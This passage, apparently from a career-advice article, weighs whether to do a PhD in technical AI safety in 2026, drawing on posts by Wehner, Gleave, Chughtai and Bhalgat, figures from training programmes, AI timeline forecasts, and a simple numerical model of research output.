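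Chughtai appears not to have used his option to do a PhD. This fits his argument, because an option can be worth having even if something better comes along, but it is very weak evidence of how much the option was worth. Suppose one person thinks a PhD will be the best choice for 40% of applicants with good offers, and a sceptic thinks 10%. The first expects 60% of offers to go unused and the sceptic expects 90%, so a single unused offer favours the sceptic by only three to two. If ten such applicants independently turned down their offers, the evidence would favour the sceptic by about 58 to one, but it still wouldn't show how much a PhD helps the people who accept.

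## The case against a PhD, and shorter forecasts, 2025 to 2026

In early 2026, someone who had started and then quit a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany published *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* on the EA Forum. Jan Wehner almost certainly wrote it, since the same replies to comments appear on Wehner's forum account. Wehner now works on technical AI governance at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The writer calls the post's arguments "somewhat hot takes", accepts that a PhD is sometimes the right choice, and is less confident about countries other than Germany.

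Most of these arguments are about enrolling in a PhD, which Chughtai did not defend. They still matter to his readers, because applying does little for someone who would turn down any offer.

### Distance from the labs

Wehner first objects that most academic papers change nothing. Some deal with problems that don't matter in practice, and others never reach anyone who could use them. Researchers inside a company can implement their own solutions, and they hear about urgent safety problems as they come up. Academics often have to guess what the problems are, and many first ask whether an idea would make a publishable paper.

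Gleave largely agrees that academic incentives have little to do with real-world effects. He suggests that students compensate by attending safety conferences, working from an office with other safety researchers, or interning on a safety team. These steps should help them choose problems, but they don't get the results adopted. Wehner concedes that this matters less for fundamental research, which is supposed to provide material for later breakthroughs.

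Company researchers face other obstacles. A former OpenAI employee told the news site Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication, and that most of their comments were about appearances. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the review also affected which projects people were willing to start. Researchers at a lab may therefore find it harder to share their findings outside it, although they may find it easier to influence the lab's models.

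Universities also have much less computing power than companies. Transformer reports that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, and Gleave told the site that academic computer science isn't set up to support that. PhD students usually can't inspect the internals of the best closed models. But access varies inside companies, and some employees say they have little more access than academics do.

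When a commenter asked how much this mattered, Wehner called it "a medium-sized deal". Running a large existing model or lightly retraining it isn't very expensive. Interpretability, benchmarks, theory and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) need relatively little computing power. An academic can show that an idea works on a small model, but someone with a larger budget then has to like it enough to try it at scale. Wehner regularly dropped ideas for lack of computing power.

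Chughtai counts computing power as an advantage of a PhD, but he is comparing it with independent research.

In *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?*, Bhalgat (2025) warns that the field moves so fast that a large new model may solve a student's research problem, or make it irrelevant, halfway through the degree. Bhalgat, who had spent four years as a PhD student in computer vision at Oxford, recommends problems that are likely to stay relevant, such as evaluation and safety. He would skip the PhD for topics where progress depends mostly on scale, such as video generation. This is fairly good news for safety applicants, who might already want to do much of the work that universities can still afford.

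### Supervision and working alone

Wehner thinks a PhD can be a poor place to learn, because students find out whether a project worked only after months or years, and may get one meeting a week with a supervisor who isn't an expert in their area. Gleave's main argument for PhDs also relies on weekly feedback, and his minimum is only an hour every other week, so they don't really disagree about how often students need to meet their supervisors. A supervisor with good judgement can reject a bad idea in the first meeting, but a student whose supervisor works in another area may not learn that the idea is bad until reviewers point it out.

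Participants in an EA Forum discussion, *What's the causal effect of a PhD*, had different guesses about how much a PhD improves research taste. One thought it depended entirely on the advisor's taste and availability. Another pointed out that students also learn from each other and from trying many ideas quickly. Someone familiar with Berkeley was about 95% confident that a PhD there improves taste at all, which is a low bar for a five-year degree, and said Berkeley itself might explain much of the improvement.

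Students' freedom varies as well. Wehner notes that some professors hire students for a particular grant-funded project, which removes the main attraction of a PhD. Others micromanage or reject most of a student's ideas. Gleave had almost complete control over his time and an advisor who wanted good research rather than just publications. A commenter on Gleave's post would tell any new student that they don't have to do what the professor says, but that is risky advice for someone whose salary comes from the professor's grant.

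Good supervisors for safety research may be getting harder to find. Another commenter there said in 2024 that many of the academics willing to supervise it were leaving for industry. Many students want to work on it, however. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that the demand for advisors had pushed some language researchers into mechanistic interpretability. This is a reason for applicants to check how long a possible advisor has worked on the subject.

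Wehner also complains that a PhD can make students unhappy. They often work alone on hard problems with little structure, and then reviewers reject the paper or another group publishes the same result first. A commenter on Gleave's post had made much the same point. Wehner is mainly comparing a PhD with a job in a team, where a manager checks in more often, so the argument is not a reason to prefer independent research to a PhD.

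### Leaving, and having no plan

Wehner warns that a PhD takes three to seven years, a long time for anyone with short timelines. Chughtai answers that students can leave, and Wehner did. Before starting, Wehner had resolved to review the decision later and quit if the PhD was no longer right. When the time came, Wehner was unhappy and unproductive, and no longer believed the work would make a difference.

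But Wehner also knows students who should quit and don't, because leaving feels like failing or letting people down. This makes the option to leave less valuable to them than it seems. Wehner's solution is to decide before starting when to review the PhD and what would justify leaving.

Wehner lists not knowing what else to do as one bad reason for doing a PhD, and many of the people Chughtai was writing for were in that position. Wehner would rather they tried an internship or a fellowship first, but many of them had just finished one. They can follow both pieces of advice by applying in December and trying something else before the PhD starts.

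Bhalgat recommends a longer trial of one to three years in industry. That would help people find out what they want, but someone who applied in December 2026 would then start a PhD in 2028 at the earliest.

Wehner also gives a reason in favour of PhDs that Chughtai and Gleave don't. A safety organisation that loses one applicant will probably hire another who also cares about safety, but a PhD place might otherwise go to someone with no interest in it. In that case, the student adds a safety researcher to the field. If an organisation's second choice would have been 90% as good, taking the job adds only a tenth of a researcher, plus whatever the second choice does instead. The argument is weaker for research groups that only take students interested in safety, since another such student would probably fill the place.

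A PhD place may also be easier to get than a job at a safety organisation. Wehner says that good but not elite programmes often accept people who can't get into these organisations. In a short post listed on the EA Forum's *Career choice* page, a coach who has advised more than 70 people changing careers complains that safety organisations say they desperately need talent and then reject most applicants. But universities have become less dependable too, given the recent cuts in American admissions.

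A commenter on *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* thought that people who want to do research should take a PhD place if they can get one, because it is the easiest research funding to get without a doctorate. Students can still attend fellowships and training programmes during the PhD. The commenter also recommended that people first work a normal job to find out whether they want to do research or just want to stay at university.

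### Whether employers want the degree

Wehner writes that machine learning and AI safety employers care much more about good work than about degrees, and that the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. These two examples show that people can succeed without a PhD, but not how often they do.

Commenters on Gleave's post discussed hiring in 2024. One said that OpenAI and Anthropic often hired people without PhDs, usually with some earlier research or engineering experience, and that these people got at least some mentoring. Another had joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree, after publishing papers with little guidance, but warned against generalising from such an unusual case. According to the thread, Google DeepMind had required PhDs for research scientists, though not for research engineers, but was perhaps becoming less strict. One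 participant thought that five years as a research engineer taught research skills about as well as most PhDs, and probably somewhat better.

Bhalgat similarly wrote in 2025 that people could get strong research-engineering jobs with a master's degree, and sometimes with a bachelor's, provided they joined research projects, released code and co-authored a few papers. Bhalgat added that three or four years in such a job often gave them more relevant experience than a PhD, especially in areas that need a lot of data and computing power.

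A PhD still matters for the professorships and government jobs that Chughtai mentioned. Bhalgat says some national laboratories also require one, and Wehner thinks it adds credibility in AI governance and helps people get promoted in some organisations. The credential is therefore a poor main reason to do a PhD for someone who wants to be an engineer at a frontier lab, but a better one for someone who hopes to advise a government or run a university group.

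### What the short programmes lead to

Training programmes report impressive results. In 2025 MATS said it had trained more than 450 researchers in three and a half years. Of those who finished before 2025, 80% were working in AI safety or security, and 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field that were still active. LASR Labs, a 13-week programme in London where teams of three or four write a research paper, says 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security.

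The programmes reported these figures themselves, and both select promising people who already want to work in the field. Many of them might have found safety jobs anyway. Comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out would be more informative. The figures also don't show how the same people would have done with a PhD. LASR Labs says some alumni are doing safety research in PhD programmes, so its 90% may include PhD students.

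A three-month programme is only a short-term alternative to a PhD. In the latest MATS round at the time, 75 of the 98 participants were staying for a six-month extension, but they would still need a job, a grant or a PhD afterwards. The 80% figure suggests that most alumni do eventually find something.

Competition has increased since many of those alumni got in. Transformer reported in late 2025 that applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years. The program's admission rate was almost as low as Harvard's.

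Pay also varies much more outside universities. Transformer puts the average computer science PhD stipend at about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. According to a notice on the EA Forum, MATS has advertised residencies, open only to experienced researchers, at $155,000 to $285,000 for independent, full-time safety work. A newcomer choosing between a stipend and a short grant can't count on pay like OpenAI's or MATS's.

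### Graduating in 2032

Someone who applies in December 2026 would start in autumn 2027 and, if the PhD takes five years, graduate in 2032. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. If the new forecast is right, AI will be more capable than that student well before they graduate.

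The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), he gave a median of 2040 for full automation, about eight years after the student graduates. He also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, when the student would be in the first or second year. Matching AI researchers and automating all work are different milestones, so Patel and Erdil disagree somewhat less than they seem to.

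The important date for this decision is when a person's own research stops being useful, which could differ between kinds of work. Wehner forecasts that AI will speed up most areas of AI capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for safety research, because capabilities research has clearer measures of success and relies more on engineering than on new insights. If so, skill at choosing research problems may stay useful for longer than engineering skill, which favours a PhD. But capabilities would also advance faster than safety, which makes safety work in the next few years more urgent.

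### How much the forecast matters

The numbers in this example are invented. Let T be the number of useful years left when the PhD would start, and suppose that someone who goes straight to work produces one unit of useful research a year. They produce T units in total. A PhD student produces half a unit a year for five years and then m units a year. If T is more than five, the student's total is

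2.5 + m × (T − 5).

The PhD comes out ahead when T is more than 6.25 years if m is 3, or more than 10 years if m is 1.5. The threefold figure comes from a commenter on Gleave's post, who offered it as a plausible guess.

Suppose T is equally likely to be 1 or 13, which roughly corresponds to AI overtaking researchers in late 2028 or 2040. On average, direct work then produces 7 units, while the PhD produces 13.5 if m is 3 and 7.5 if m is 1.5.

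If T were certain to be 7, the PhD would produce 8.5 units with the higher m and 5.5 with the lower one. So with m at 1.5, someone sure of seven years should go straight to work, while someone who thinks one year and thirteen are equally likely should narrowly prefer the PhD, even though both expect seven years on average. This is because the PhD in this example never produces over 2.5 units less than going straight to work, but its advantage keeps growing if AI takes longer.

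The size of m matters even more. If the later date moves forward by two years, so that T is 1 or 11, the PhD and direct work tie at 6 units when m is 1.5. When m is 3, the PhD is still well ahead, at 10.5 units to 6. An applicant may therefore learn more by checking how good an advisor is than by reading another forecast.

The worst case for the PhD is that AI arrives just as the student graduates, in 2032. If it arrives in 2028, the student produces little either way, and choosing the PhD loses only half a unit. If m is 1.5 and AI arrives in either one year or 13 (T = 1 or T = 13), the PhD is the better choice when the later date has at least a 25% chance. If the earlier date is five years away instead of one, the later date needs a chance of more than 62%.

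The example leaves out several things, some of which change the answer. The table shows the average output when T is equally likely to be 1 or 13.

| Assumption | Direct work | PhD, m = 3 | PhD, m = 1.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | 7 | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| Work during the PhD counts for nothing | 7 | 12 | 6 |
| Work during the PhD counts in full | 7 | 15 | 9 |
| People in jobs become 50% more productive after five years | 9 | 13.5 | 7.5 |
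| Work loses two thirds of its value per decade of delay | 3.9 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Work loses nine tenths of its value per decade of delay | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

With m at 3, the PhD comes out ahead in every case, but only narrowly when early work is worth ten times as much as work a decade later. Todd, replying to Lawsen, estimated that it was worth three to ten times as much. With m at 1.5, the PhD comes out behind in four of the six cases. People also learn in jobs, so m should measure only how much more a person would improve by doing a PhD than by working. Few people can estimate this accurately before they have met their advisor.

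The table also treats a unit of research as equally valuable in both futures. If AI arrives in 2028, there may be few safety researchers and little time, so each year of work could matter more. If m is 1.5, direct work is better when a unit is worth over three times as much in the short future as in the long one. If m is 3, the threshold rises to 27 times.

Leaving early helps most in the worst case. If AI arrives after five years and the student leaves for direct work after two, they produce 4 units instead of 2.5. But they would need to recognise in time that AI was close, and then quit, which Wehner says many unhappy students fail to do.

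Work done during the PhD may matter most. Some students can do safety research throughout the degree, and a commenter on Gleave's post gave Stephen Casper as an example. If that work is as useful as what the same person would do in a job, doing the PhD doesn't reduce the student's useful output, even if AI arrives before graduation. Half a unit a year is too high an estimate for a student who spends those years on unrelated projects or writes papers that nobody uses.
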